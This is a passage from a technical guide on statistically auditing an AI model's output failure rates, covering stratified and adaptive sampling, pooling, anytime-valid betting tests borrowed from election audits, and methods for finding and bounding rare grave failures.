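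If she matches strata by their labels, pairing failures with failures and passes with passes, at most one pair disagrees. Her calculated standard error would then be zero or 0.1 points, when the true one is 0.54. Mosaferi and Sugasawa (2026), in *Bayesian Estimation of Variance under Fine Stratification via Mean-Variance Smoothing*, warn that pairing on sample results can understate the variance, and recommend fixing the pairs before sampling, using known characteristics such as size or location. Pairs are also better than larger groups, because collapsing more strata together increases the bias.

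Old data can provide good pairs of strata. Ernst, Huggins and Bailie (1986), in *Two New Variance Estimation Techniques*, paired 378 strata of the US Current Population Survey, which measures employment. They used 1980 census figures to search for the pairing with the least bias across eight characteristics, including unemployment. The bias was about 6% of the average for random pairings. To test how well the pairs would work as the data aged, they recalculated the bias with 1970 census figures. It was 11% or 18% of the random level, depending on the version of the formula. An auditor could pair strata in the same way, using failure rates from an earlier audit.

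Pairing strata of similar size worked much less well. Its bias was about 60% of the random level under the unadjusted formula and about a third above the random level under the formula that adjusts for differences in size. Ernst and colleagues point out that the adjusted formula can understate the variance.

Statisticians still use the method. Ash (2022), in *Evaluating the First-Stage Sample Design for the 2020 Redesign*, uses the collapsed-strata variance to compare designs for the US Consumer Expenditure Surveys. Some software collapses strata automatically, such as the statistics package SAS, which combines all strata that have only one sampled unit, according to its manual page *The SURVEYREG Procedure*. This could put unrelated strata together, so an auditor should choose the groups herself before she sees any labels.

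Mosaferi and Sugasawa propose a method that avoids pairing. They assume that the average and the variance change smoothly along some known characteristic of the strata, fit a curve to each, and take every stratum's variance from the variance curve. They report that the method performed well in simulations and on data from a US survey of family growth. The method, like good pairing, depends on the characteristic being related to the results.

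### Weights after a merge

If the auditor merges two strata that she sampled at different rates, she cannot treat their labels as one random sample. Suppose two strata each contain 30,000 outputs and have failure rates of 1% and 9%, so the merged stratum has a failure rate of 5%. She has 300 labels from the first, with 3 failures, and 100 from the second, with 9 failures. Pooling the labels gives 12 failures in 400, or 3%. This estimate is too low because three quarters of the labels come from the stratum with the lower failure rate, which contains only half of the outputs.

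Keeping the original stratum weights fixes this. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which studies adaptive allocation for testing machine-learning models, writes the stratified estimate so that each label counts for the number of outputs it represents. Each label represents 100 outputs in the first stratum and 300 in the second. The estimate is then 3 × 100 + 9 × 300 = 3,000 failures out of 60,000 outputs, which is the correct 5%.

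Neyman allocation tends to produce the opposite error, because it favours the more variable stratum. It would divide the 400 labels into about 103 and 297, and pooling them would give about 6.9%. The error disappears only if the strata have the same failure rate or the auditor sampled them at the same rate. C2 and D nearly meet the second condition. They are equal in size and get about 79 and 83 labels, so pooling gives 57.3% instead of 57.5%.

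The auditor can avoid the problem by using merged strata only to decide where to sample next. She records which original stratum each label came from and keeps the original weights in the estimate. MC-ULCB similarly weights the finest explored strata separately. If she draws later labels at random from the merged stratum, she can sort them into the original strata and treat them as a post-stratified sample.

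### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging two strata, which treats their failure rates as equal, and keeping them separate, which treats the rates as unrelated. It moves each stratum's estimate towards the average of similar strata, and further when the stratum has few labels.

Suppose the auditor has many small strata and expects their failure rates to average 4%, with most below 10%. She can describe this with a Beta(2, 48) distribution, which acts like 50 earlier labels with 2 failures. If a stratum has *f* failures in *n* labels, its pooled estimate is

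$$\frac{f+2}{n+50}=\frac{n}{n+50}\cdot\frac fn+\frac{50}{n+50}\cdot 4\%.$$

With no failures in 10 labels, the estimate is 2/60, or 3.3%. With none in 200 labels, it is 0.8%, because the stratum's labels outweigh the prior.

If the distribution is right, pooling makes estimates for small strata much more accurate. With 10 labels, a stratum's raw failure rate is typically off by about 6.1 percentage points, while the pooled estimate is off by 2.5. With 200 labels, the errors are 1.4 and 1.2. Most of the benefit with 10 labels comes from the prior, since ignoring the labels and assuming 4% everywhere would give an error of 2.7 points.

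In a hierarchical model, the auditor estimates the prior from all the strata together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a model to estimate how often a language model answers correctly in each part of a subject. Each subject has its own prior, shared by all its parts, so the estimates for parts with few questions also use data from the rest of the subject. The model does not pool data across subjects.

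Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing any labels, the auditor has no reason to expect one stratum in the pool to fail more often than another. This assumption is doubtful for groups A to D. If D had 25 failures in 50 labels, the Beta(2, 48) prior would pull its estimate down from 50% to 27%. Strata that she formed because she expected them to fail more often should have their own prior.

The model also needs an accurate estimate of how much failure rates vary between strata. This is hard to get from only a few strata, and adding labels within them doesn't solve the problem. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulation that pooled repeated answers from two language models, each with its own bias. The 90% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with one answer per language model and only 68% of the time with ten. Coverage stayed at 90%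 when the simulation used the true variation between language models instead of an estimate.

An auditor can compare pooled and separate models by how well they predict results not used to fit them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this for five laboratory tasks and selected a model that pooled across them.

Pooling, like the prior counts that protect against a clean pilot, is safer for planning the allocation than for making the final estimate of the overall failure rate. If the auditor allocated labels to groups A to D by Neyman allocation and then applied the Beta(2, 48) prior to those groups in the final calculation, her estimate would average about 3.5% instead of 3.75%. The prior would raise A's estimated rate and lower those of C and D, and these errors would not cancel.

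## Keeping estimates and error margins valid after adapting

An auditor who has reallocated labels between strata, redrawn their boundaries or stopped early still has to report a failure rate and a margin of error. The usual formulas assume that she fixed her plan before seeing any data. If she uses them after adapting, her estimate may be biased and her standard error too small. Her 95% interval may also miss the true rate much more than 5% of the time if she keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable. A method that fixes one of these problems may leave the others.

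### Why pooled estimates are biased

Suppose a stratum has a failure rate of 10%. The auditor labels 10 outputs and stops if none fails. Otherwise she labels 90 more and uses the failure rate among all 100.

| First 10 labels | Probability | Average rate in the first 10 | Average rate in all her labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 34.9% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one failure | 65.1% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
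| Overall average | | 10% | 6.9% |

The first 10 labels give an unbiased estimate because the zeros balance the high results. The next 90 labels bring the high results back towards 10%, but the samples that gave zeros get no more labels, so the average falls to 6.9%.

Each label is still a fair random draw. An audit finds 6.9 failures in 69 labels on average, so dividing the total failures by the total labels across many such audits would give 10%. The bias arises because an audit that stops after 10 labels counts as much as one that continues to 100 when the audits' estimates are averaged.

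Adaptive allocation has the same effect when it undersamples strata that look clean. In the running example, the plain Neyman formula gives A no further labels after a clean pilot of 50. If the auditor pools all her labels and the pilot finds the expected number of failures elsewhere, her estimate for A averages about 0.15% instead of 0.5%, which lowers her overall estimate by about 0.25 percentage points. The half-proportional rule, which guards against clean pilots, also reduces this bias to about 0.02 percentage points because it gives A at least 300 more labels after any pilot.

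Carfagna and Missiroli, in *Optimal adaptive sample allocation in stratified sampling under budget constraints*, put the units of each stratum in random order before the survey starts, so the results determine only how far down each list the survey goes. They describe their estimates as unbiased, but a fixed order does not help in the example above. An auditor who reads either the first 10 or the first 100 outputs on a random list still gets 6.9% on average.

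Their simulations were unlikely to reveal the problem because they used normally distributed data, where a sample's average is independent of its variance. Allocating by variance therefore favours neither low nor high averages. With pass-or-fail verdicts, however, the variance depends entirely on the sample's failure rate.

### Fixed weights and separate labels

Carfagna and Missiroli also describe an older remedy, which Steven Thompson and George Seber proposed in 1996. The survey team calculates an estimate from each phase and combines the estimates with weights chosen before the survey. The combined estimate is unbiased if the team samples every stratum in every phase.

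In the example, the auditor would label 10 more outputs after a clean first round and 90 more otherwise. She might weight the first-round rate 30% and the second-round rate 70%, whatever the size of the second round. Each rate averages 10%, so the combination does too. If she pooled the labels instead, her estimate would average 8.6% even though she always draws a second sample. Carfagna and Missiroli object that the two conditions reduce efficiency. Here, for instance, a second round of 10 labels gets the same weight as one of 90.

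The auditor can also keep the labels she uses for planning out of the estimate. Suppose she uses 200 labels for a pilot, 50 in each group, and finds no failures in A and the expected number in the other groups. She then allocates the other 800 by the half-proportional rule. If she discards the pilot labels, her estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. If she has decided in advance to give the pilot's stratified estimate a weight of 20%, the standard error falls to 0.42 points, close to the 0.41 she would calculate by pooling all 1,000 labels.

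Fixed weights also let the auditor keep the labels she used to search for new strata. Suppose she uses the first 500 of her 1,000 labels to find the split of C. She can calculate one estimate from those labels with C whole and another from the second 500 with C split, then average the two. The standard error is then 0.40 points, compared with 0.54 if she discards the first 500 labels and 0.41 if she leaves C whole throughout. The average is unbiased because the labels she used to choose the new boundary do not enter the estimate that uses it.

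### Correcting for the chance of selection

Another approach is to choose a stratum at random before each label. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, describes a version that stays unbiased while the probabilities change. If the auditor picks stratum *h* with probability $\pi_h$ and then labels a random output from it, she records the score

$$Z=\frac{W_h}{\pi_h}\,X,$$

where *X* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The average score is $\sum_h \pi_h (W_h/\pi_h)p_h$. The probabilities cancel, which leaves the overall failure rate *p*. She may change the probabilities after every label, provided she sets them before the next draw and never gives any stratum a probability of zero. The average of a fixed number of scores is then unbiased.

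With the Neyman shares as probabilities, 1,000 labels give a standard error of 0.43 points in the running example, slightly worse than 0.41 because the number of labels in each stratum is again partly random. Very low probabilities are risky. If the auditor picked A only 1% of the time, one failure there would count as 70. *Sampling with adaptive drawing probabilities* (Panahbehagh, Tillé and Khanzadi) develops unbiased estimators for a related design that updates the selection probabilities of individual units as results arrive.

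Biologists have developed corrections for surveys that take extra samples only where the first round finds something. Salehi and Smith (2005), in *Two-stage sequential sampling*, used an approach called Murthy's estimator, and Panahbehagh, Smith and colleagues, in *Multi-species attributes as the condition for adaptive sampling of rare species*, give the formula. It starts from the first-round rate, which is unbiased, and averages it over all the orders in which the team could have drawn the same final sample under its rule. For pass-or-fail labels with at least one failure in the first round, this simplifies to

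$$\frac{\text{failure rate among all the labels}}{\text{chance that a random first round from those labels has a failure}} .$$

If the auditor's 100 labels contain 10 failures, a random 10 of those labels include at least one failure 67% of the time. Her corrected estimate is 10% divided by 0.67, or about 15%. It is higher than the observed 10% to offset the third of audits that end with an estimate of zero.

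The next table compares the methods for the stratum with a 10% failure rate. The typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from 10%.

| Method | Average number of labels | Average estimate | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all labels | 69 | 6.9% | 6.4 |
| Murthy's estimator | 69 | 10% | 7.5 |
| Second sample always drawn, weights of 30% and 70% | 72 | 10% | 5.2 |
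| Fixed sample, no early stopping | 69 | 10% | 3.6 |

Murthy's estimator removes the bias but has a larger typical error than pooling. The fixed sample does best by far, so stopping early is worthwhile only if the labels it saves are more useful in other strata. Panahbehagh and colleagues also found mixed results in simulated surveys of endangered mussels, which used the number of other animals present to decide where to sample more. Their best designs had half the variance of a simple random sample of the same size, but in many settings the designs brought no gain.

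Some statisticians accept a little bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. *An adaptive two-stage sequential design for sampling rare and clustered populations* (Brown, Salehi and colleagues, 2008) proposed a design in which the size of each area's second sample is proportional to the number of finds in its first, and gave an unbiased estimator for it. *Efficient estimators for adaptive stratified sequential sampling* (Salehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2010) derived an unbiased estimate of that estimator's variance and considered a version of the design with a fixed total sample size. It also introduced two biased estimators of the population value, which were more efficient than the existing ones in simulations of honey producers in Kurdistan and of zirconium in a region of the moon.

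An auditor has less reason to accept that tradeoff, because the bias from neglecting clean strata makes the system look safer than it is. Moradi and Salehi (2009), in *An adaptive allocation sampling design*, note that biologists tend to use the ordinary stratified estimate even after adapting, and propose an allocation designed to suit that estimate.

### Standard errors after adapting

An unbiased estimate can still come with a misleading margin of error. In the example with 10 or 100 labels, the auditor who stops early reports a failure rate of zero and a standard error of zero. If she continues, she typically calculates a standard error of about 3 points. The typical error of her method is 6.4 points, so in both cases she overstates her precision.

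Keeping the phases separate also simplifies estimating the variance. The auditor estimates the variance of each phase's estimate from that phase's labels alone, multiplies it by the square of the phase's weight, and adds the results. The sum needs no term for correlation between the phases, because the second-phase estimate equals the true rate on average whatever happened in the first. The resulting variance estimate is unbiased if each phase has at least two labels in every stratum. But in a stratum where failures are rare, most samples still give a variance estimate of zero, and a few give one that is much too high.

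Brown and colleagues mention two other options. Bryan Manly proposed correcting both the bias and the standard error with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole survey on simulated populations built from the sample. A survey of sea scallops used the Rao–Blackwell method, which, like Murthy's estimator, averages over possible orders of drawing.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Checking the results repeatedly makes errors more likely, even if the auditor samples at random with a fixed allocation. Suppose she calculates a 95% interval after every hundredth label, up to 1,000. Each interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is about 19%. If she stops at the first interval that supports her claim, she can be wrong nearly four times as often as she states.

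Anytime-valid inference keeps its stated error probability no matter how often the auditor looks at the data or when she stops sampling. One way to do this is to treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose she wants to show that fewer than 5% of the assistant's outputs fail. She starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that at least 5% fail.

Before each label, the auditor sets the terms of her next bet. For example, her wealth might be multiplied by 0.75 if the output fails and by 1.0132 if it passes. If exactly 5% of outputs fail, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 1.0132 = 1, and if more fail, it is below 1. Her wealth therefore cannot grow on average if the hypothesis that at least 5% fail is true. If she starts with 1 dollar and finds 3 failures in 100 labels, she ends with 1.50 dollars, which is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

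The general formula for her wealth after *t* labels is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(r-X_i)\big),$$

where *r* is the rate she is betting against, $X_i$ is 1 if output *i* fails and 0 if it passes, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. In the example, *r* is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.263. The bet must be small enough that her wealth never becomes negative. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, use this kind of betting to audit elections, with an adjustment for sampling without replacement.

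The auditor rejects the hypothesis when her wealth reaches 20 dollars. If the hypothesis is true, her average wealth when she stops is at most 1 dollar, so the probability that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1/20. For an error probability of α, the threshold is 1/α dollars. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds throughout the audit, so she can check her wealth after each label without increasing the error probability.

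The bets in the example are optimal if the true rate is 3.75%. With a simple random sample, they take about 1,670 labels on average to reach 20 dollars. An ordinary test with a fixed sample of about 1,720 would have an 80% chance of rejecting the hypothesis, but if it did not reject, the auditor could not simply add more labels and test again. In practice she does not know the best bet size, but she can adjust it as she learns. Her wealth grows slowly if she bets too little, and she loses most of it at the first few failures if she bets too much.

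Betting against every possible failure rate at once gives a confidence sequence, a margin of error that holds throughout the audit. At any point, it contains the failure rates against which the bettor's wealth has never reached the threshold. In Waudby-Smith and colleagues' example of a tied election, their method ruled out a vote share of 45% or less after 975 ballots but never ruled out the true 50%.

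A confidence sequence also gives a sensible interval when a first round of 10 finds no failures. Even the largest permitted bets rule out only failure rates above 26%, so the interval still contains the true rate of 10%. The estimate is still zero, because anytime-valid methods keep the interval and the test valid but do not correct bias in the estimate.

### Permitted and forbidden choices

The average multiplier stays at or below 1 as long as every choice about the next draw depends only on earlier results. The auditor may stop at any time, continue after reaching the threshold, change the size of her bets, and choose which stratum to sample next. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) states the same condition for sampling decisions in election audits.

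The auditor must not set a bet after reading the output it applies to, or leave out labels that made her lose a bet. She also must not replace random draws with outputs that look safe, since the multiplier of 1 is valid only if each output is a random draw from its stratum. She must not give up a losing bet and start again with a new dollar either, because ten starts would give her up to ten chances to reject a true hypothesis. She could instead divide her first dollar among ten betting plans and add up the results.

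### Election audits with strata

With several strata, different combinations of stratum failure rates can produce the same overall rate. For example, if two strata of equal size have an overall failure rate of 5%, their individual rates could be 0% and 10%, 5% and 5%, or 10% and 0%. To reject an overall rate of 5%, the audit must rule out every pair of rates that averages 5%.

Election auditors developed tests for this problem. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly chosen paper ballots until there is strong evidence for the reported result, and otherwise goes on to a full hand count. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit confirms a wrong result. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for combining different kinds of evidence from different counties. SUITE tests every division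 of error among the strata that would overturn the reported result, and the audit can stop only when it has ruled out all of them.

For each division, SUITE calculates a P-value in each stratum. This is the probability of seeing results at least as favourable as the actual ones if the stratum had the error rate that the division assigns to it. It then combines the P-values by Fisher's method, using the statistic

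$$\chi=-2\sum_h \ln p_h ,$$

where $p_h$ here is the P-value from stratum *h*. With *K* strata, SUITE compares this statistic with a chi-square distribution with 2*K* degrees of freedom. The division with the largest combined P-value decides whether the audit can stop.

Suppose the auditor labels 60 outputs in each of the two equal strata and finds no failures in the first and 3 in the second.

| Assumed failure rates | P-value, first stratum | P-value, second stratum | Combined P-value |
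|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.046 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 10% and 0% | 0.002 | 1 | 0.013 |

The auditor can rule out the last pair but not the first two. To rule out the first pair, she needs more labels from the second stratum, because no sample from the first stratum can be evidence against a failure rate of at least 0%.

Ottoboni and colleagues designed SUITE for Colorado, where voting systems differed between counties. In counties that together had 98.2% of the voters, auditors could compare individual paper ballots with the machine's record of each one. Elsewhere they could only read a sample of ballots and count the votes, which takes many more ballots to provide equally strong evidence.

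Their first example has 110,000 ballots, 9.1% of them from counties without individual records, and a winning margin of 1.8% of all ballots. At a risk limit of 10%, a sample of 700 ballots from the counties with records and 500 from the others confirmed a correct result in 94% of 10,000 simulated audits. The audit would have needed about 14,000 ballots if no county had kept individual records, and 263 if every county had kept them and the audit found no errors.

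The second example has 2 million ballots and a margin of about 20%. At a risk limit of 5%, samples of 43 and 15 ballots confirmed the result in all 10,000 simulations, compared with 31 ballots if every county had individual records. In a third example, the reported margin is just over 1% but the candidates are actually tied. After 500 ballots from counties with records and 1,000 from the others, the largest combined P-value was over 25%, so the audit had to continue.

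Ottoboni and colleagues warn that an audit that grows in stages must use sequential tests within strata or adjust for repeated looks at the data. Otherwise the true risk can be much larger than the stated limit. Fisher's method also requires the tests in different strata to be independent. An auditor can break this requirement by using results from one stratum to decide how many outputs to label in another.

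### Multiplying the evidence

*Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) combines strata by multiplying wealth instead of P-values. For each division of failures among the strata, the auditor bets against the assumed rate in every stratum and multiplies the resulting wealth. If the assumed rates are correct, the product cannot grow on average. She rejects the overall hypothesis when the product has reached the threshold for every division. The P-value for a division is 1 divided by its product, and the largest of these is the overall P-value. The method lets her stop or continue sampling in each stratum separately.

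A simple alternative is to calculate an upper bound for each stratum, splitting the error probability equally between the two strata, and average the bounds. Hait reports that Spertus and colleagues show this is needlessly conservative. The next table shows the difference for the two equal strata when the auditor finds no failures. It gives the number of labels she needs to reject an overall rate of 5%, with an error probability of 5%.

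| Method | Clean labels needed, both strata together |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample of the whole population | 59 |
| Multiplying wealth | 60 |
| Fisher's method | 94 |
| Separate upper bounds | 144 |

The figure of 60 is a best case for multiplying wealth, because it requires the largest permitted bets, and a single failure would then lose all the wealth. Smaller bets need more clean labels but leave some wealth after occasional failures.

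Separate bounds require more labels as the number of strata grows. Hait compares them with a single interval for the overall rate when all strata have equal size and similar variation. With *K* strata, combining the separate intervals gives an interval at least $\sqrt K$ times as wide as the single one, so the auditor needs roughly *K* times as many labels to reach the same conclusion.

Separate intervals are worth using only if she has to report on each stratum or may change the stratum weights later. In that case, Hait finds that the best allocation is approximately proportional to $(W_h\sigma_h)^{2/3}$ in large samples. In the running example, this gives 339, 290, 254 and 117 labels to A, B, C and D, which is somewhat more even than Neyman allocation.

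Testing every division takes more computing as the number of strata grows. With two strata, SUITE searches along a single line of divisions and uses bounds to cover the gaps between the points it checks. If the auditor divides the failures among strata in steps of 1%, she has to check 101 divisions for two strata, 176,851 for four, and more than 4 trillion for ten.

She can reduce the work by using the same bets for every division. The logarithm of her wealth is then concave in the assumed rates, so it is lowest at an extreme division, where the failures are packed into as few strata as possible. With two equal strata, she would need to check only the two divisions that assume a failure rate of 10% in one stratum and 0% in the other. In the clean example, this would increase the number of labels she needs only slightly, from 60 to 64.

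Multiplying wealth also works when the auditor uses results from one stratum to decide where to sample next. Freestone and colleagues do this in audits that test whether a party truly won a majority of parliamentary seats. One strategy draws the next ballots from the seats with the weakest evidence, and another skips seats that the party probably lost. They prove that the combined test remains valid under such choices, and report that it is always at least as efficient as converting the wealth into P-values and combining those with Fisher's method.

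In simulations based on India's 2014 election, confirming the winning party's majority took up to almost a thousand times fewer ballots than confirming every seat it reportedly won. Most of that reduction comes from testing a weaker claim, since a party can lose many disputed seats and still have a majority. An auditor who needs an overall failure rate cannot skip strata the way this audit can skip seats.

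### Changing the strata during the audit

SUITE and Hait's methods assume that the auditor fixes the strata before sampling. But the betting argument still holds if she splits a stratum during the audit, as long as she leaves the old labels in the old stratum.

Suppose she splits C into C1 and C2, as before. One of the divisions she has to test assumes failure rates of 5% in C1 and 65% in C2, which makes 20% for C as a whole. For the labels collected before the split, she bet against a 20% rate in C. After the split, she draws new outputs at random from C1 and C2 and bets against 5% and 65%, respectively. If the assumed rates are correct, each new bet has an average multiplier of at most 1, so she can multiply the wealth from the old and new bets together. She may use all the earlier results to choose the boundary between C1 and C2.

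The guarantee fails if she sorts the old labels into C1 and C2 and recalculates the old bets as if she had known the boundary from the start. Those bets would depend on the outputs they applied to, and a split that fits noise could greatly inflate her wealth. She may merge strata under the same condition. She then uses new labels from the merged stratum to test the weighted average of the assumed rates, and still uses the old labels to test the original rates.

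Using the weighted scores *Z* is simpler. Their average is the overall failure rate whatever strata the auditor is using at the time, so she can make a single series of bets against an overall rate of 5% and change the strata between labels, without checking any divisions.

This convenience has little downside in the running example. The next table shows roughly how many labels the auditor needs to reach 20 dollars when she bets against a failure rate of 5% or more. These counts are for the best possible bets, which she would have to approximate in practice.

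| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,670 |
| Strata chosen at random with Neyman shares, weighted scores | 1,040 |
| Neyman allocation, every division tested | 1,020 |

When she tests every division, the hardest one to rule out puts most of the extra failures in A, which would fail at 1.6% instead of 0.5%. A has so many outputs that a small rise in its failure rate can bring the overall rate to 5%. An auditor who stopped sampling A after a clean pilot could not rule out this division, however many labels she added in the other groups.

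## Finding rare failures and testing for their absence

The methods so far estimate the overall failure rate or test whether it is below a limit. An auditor may instead want one example of a rare but serious failure, so that developers can look for its cause. She may also want to know whether any sizeable group of outputs fails too often, since an acceptable overall rate can hide groups like C and D.

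Estimating a failure rate, finding an example of a failure, and testing for bad groups call for different samples. To estimate a rate, an auditor needs to know every output's chance of being selected. To find an example, she should look where failures seem most likely, and she doesn't need to know those chances. To test for bad groups, she can choose which group to examine however she likes, but she must draw outputs at random within it.

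Suppose 200 of the 37,500 failing outputs are grave, for example because they recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. They make up 0.02% of the million outputs. A simple random sample of 1,000 finds at least one with probability $1-0.9998^{1000}$, or 18%. The same sample gives a poor estimate of how many there are, because the standard error is 0.045 percentage points, more than twice the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to half the rate would take about 20,000 labels.

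### The upper bound after zero failures

The other 82% of the time, the auditor finds no grave failures and her estimate is zero. She can still calculate an upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean labels is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/*n*, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

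After 1,000 clean labels the bound is 0.3%, so up to 3,000 of the million outputs could be grave failures. Lowering the bound to 200 outputs would take about 15,000 clean labels. If only one of the million outputs were a grave failure, the auditor would have to label 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

In a stratified audit with proportional allocation, the bound for the whole population is still 3/*n*. Combining separate bounds for the strata is again too conservative. With ten equal strata and 100 clean labels in each, the weighted sum of the bounds is about 3%, ten times the correct 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result even more conservative.

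Unequal allocation weakens the bound, because all the undetected failures could be in the stratum with the fewest labels for its size. Stratum A has 70% of the outputs but gets only 378 of the 1,000 labels under Neyman allocation. If no label shows a grave failure, the bound is 0.55% instead of 0.3%.

### Searching a suspected stratum

Half the outputs in D fail, so the auditor may suspect that the grave failures are there too. If all 200 are among D's 20,000 outputs, they make up 1% of D, and an auditor who labels 300 outputs from D has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all 200 are outside D, the auditor will find none among those 300.

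She can hedge by spreading the other 700 labels at random over the rest of the population. If the grave failures are outside D, this gives her a 13% chance of finding one, compared with 18% for a simple random sample of 1,000. If she thinks there is at least a 6% chance that they are all in D, the concentrated search is, by her estimate, more likely to succeed overall. Neyman allocation for the overall failure rate gives D only 77 labels, so she would have a 54% chance of finding a grave failure if they are all there.

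If none of the 300 labeled outputs in D is grave, she can conclude that at most about 1% of D is grave. She learns nothing from these labels about the other 980,000 outputs.

### Adaptive cluster sampling

Once the auditor has found a grave failure, similar outputs are an obvious place to look for more. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, developed a survey design for this situation, with examples such as rare birds and mineral deposits:

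1. Define the neighbours of every unit before sampling. If one unit is a neighbour of another, the reverse must also hold.
2. Draw a simple random sample.
3. Whenever a sampled unit meets a chosen condition, such as containing a rare bird, add all its neighbours to the sample.
4. If any of the neighbours meet the condition, add their neighbours too, and continue until no new unit meets it.

In one of Thompson's illustrations, a first sample of 10 squares on a map of 400 grows to 45.

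For an audit, the neighbours of an output could be all outputs whose embeddings are within a fixed distance of its own. Defining neighbours as the ten nearest outputs would not work, because one output can be among another's ten nearest without the reverse being true.

The plain average of the final sample is biased, because units near a hit have extra chances of selection. To correct for this, Thompson groups the units that meet the condition into networks. Sampling any member of a network leads the survey to all the others. If a network has *m* members, the chance that a random first sample of $n_1$ units from *N* includes at least one is

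$$\alpha=1-\binom{N-m}{n_1}\Big/\binom{N}{n_1}.$$

For each network found, one of his estimators divides the network's total by this probability. Units that do not meet the condition count only if they were in the first sample. The estimate is unbiased whatever the population looks like.

Suppose the 200 grave outputs form four networks of 50 near-copies, and the auditor starts with 1,000 random labels. Her chance of hitting any particular network is 4.9%. If she hits one, she finds 50 grave failures instead of one, which may help developers a great deal. If that network has 50 passing neighbours, the plain average of her labels would be about 4.5%, more than 200 times the true rate. The corrected estimate is 50/0.049, or about 1,025 grave outputs. This is far too high, but it offsets the zero estimates from the 82% of audits in which she finds no grave outputs.

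The design does not raise the chance of the first hit, which is still 18%. It also barely improves the estimate of the number of failures, with a standard error of about 441 outputs, compared with 447 for the first sample alone.

Thompson's own tests show the same weakness with pass-or-fail data. He used a map on which 21 of 400 squares contain objects, and estimated either the number of objects or the share of occupied squares. The table gives the variance of his estimator divided by that of a simple random sample with the same expected total size, so values below 1 mean the adaptive design is more precise.

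| Squares in first sample | Expected total | Number of objects | Share of occupied squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0.89 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 76 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 224 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Adaptive cluster sampling does well when units in the same network have very different values, because the extra observations correct for an unusual first one. On a second map, with 9 occupied squares holding between 1 and 86 objects, it was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling. With pass-or-fail verdicts, every member of a network has the same value. In Thompson's test of this case, the design beat simple random sampling only when the first sample covered more than about an eighth of the population, whereas labeling 1,000 of a million outputs covers only a thousandth of them. An auditor who scores how serious each failure is could gain more from the design.

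The final sample size is also hard to predict. *A Response Surface Approach to Assessing the Relative Efficiency of Adaptive Cluster Sampling* reports simulations in which the variance was extremely low only because the final sample was large. If the auditor followed up every ordinary failure, one failure in D could lead her to thousands more, so she should reserve the method for conditions that are rare everywhere. She can also begin with a stratified sample and then add neighbours, as Thompson (1989) proposes in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling*.

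### Stratified importance sampling

An automatic judge, a model that scores every output cheaply but makes errors, can direct the search without waiting for a first hit. Importance sampling gives outputs with high scores a greater chance of selection and then gives their labels less weight in the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this with strata. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, and scores determine which items the auditor draws within it. The estimate is

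$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\frac1{n_h}\sum_{i}\frac{X_i}{N_h q_i},$$

where $X_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, $N_h$ is the number of items in the stratum, and $q_i$ is the chance of picking item *i* on each draw. The correction weight $1/(N_hq_i)$ equals 1 if every item in the stratum has the same chance.

The estimate is unbiased if the draws within each stratum are independent and every item that might fail has some chance of selection. The scores do not have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased, but they determine its precision. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro derive a condition for beating ordinary stratified sampling, which amounts to requiring that the average correction weight of the failing items be below 1.

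For simplicity, treat the million outputs as one stratum. Suppose a judge gives high scores to 50,000 of them, including 160 of the 200 grave failures, and the auditor makes each high-scoring output ten times as likely to be drawn as a lower-scoring one. The correction weight is 0.145 for high-scoring outputs and 1.45 for the rest, which averages 0.41 over the grave failures. The variance therefore falls by 59% compared with a simple random sample, and the chance that 1,000 labels include at least one grave failure rises from 18% to 68%. The 40 grave failures that the judge missed account for about 70% of the remaining variance because they carry the larger weight when drawn. If the scores were unrelated to grave failures, the variance would be 38% higher than with a simple random sample.

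Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets, using classifiers for images and tabular data. The next table shows the squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of their method, with the same number of labels.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
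| Private company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
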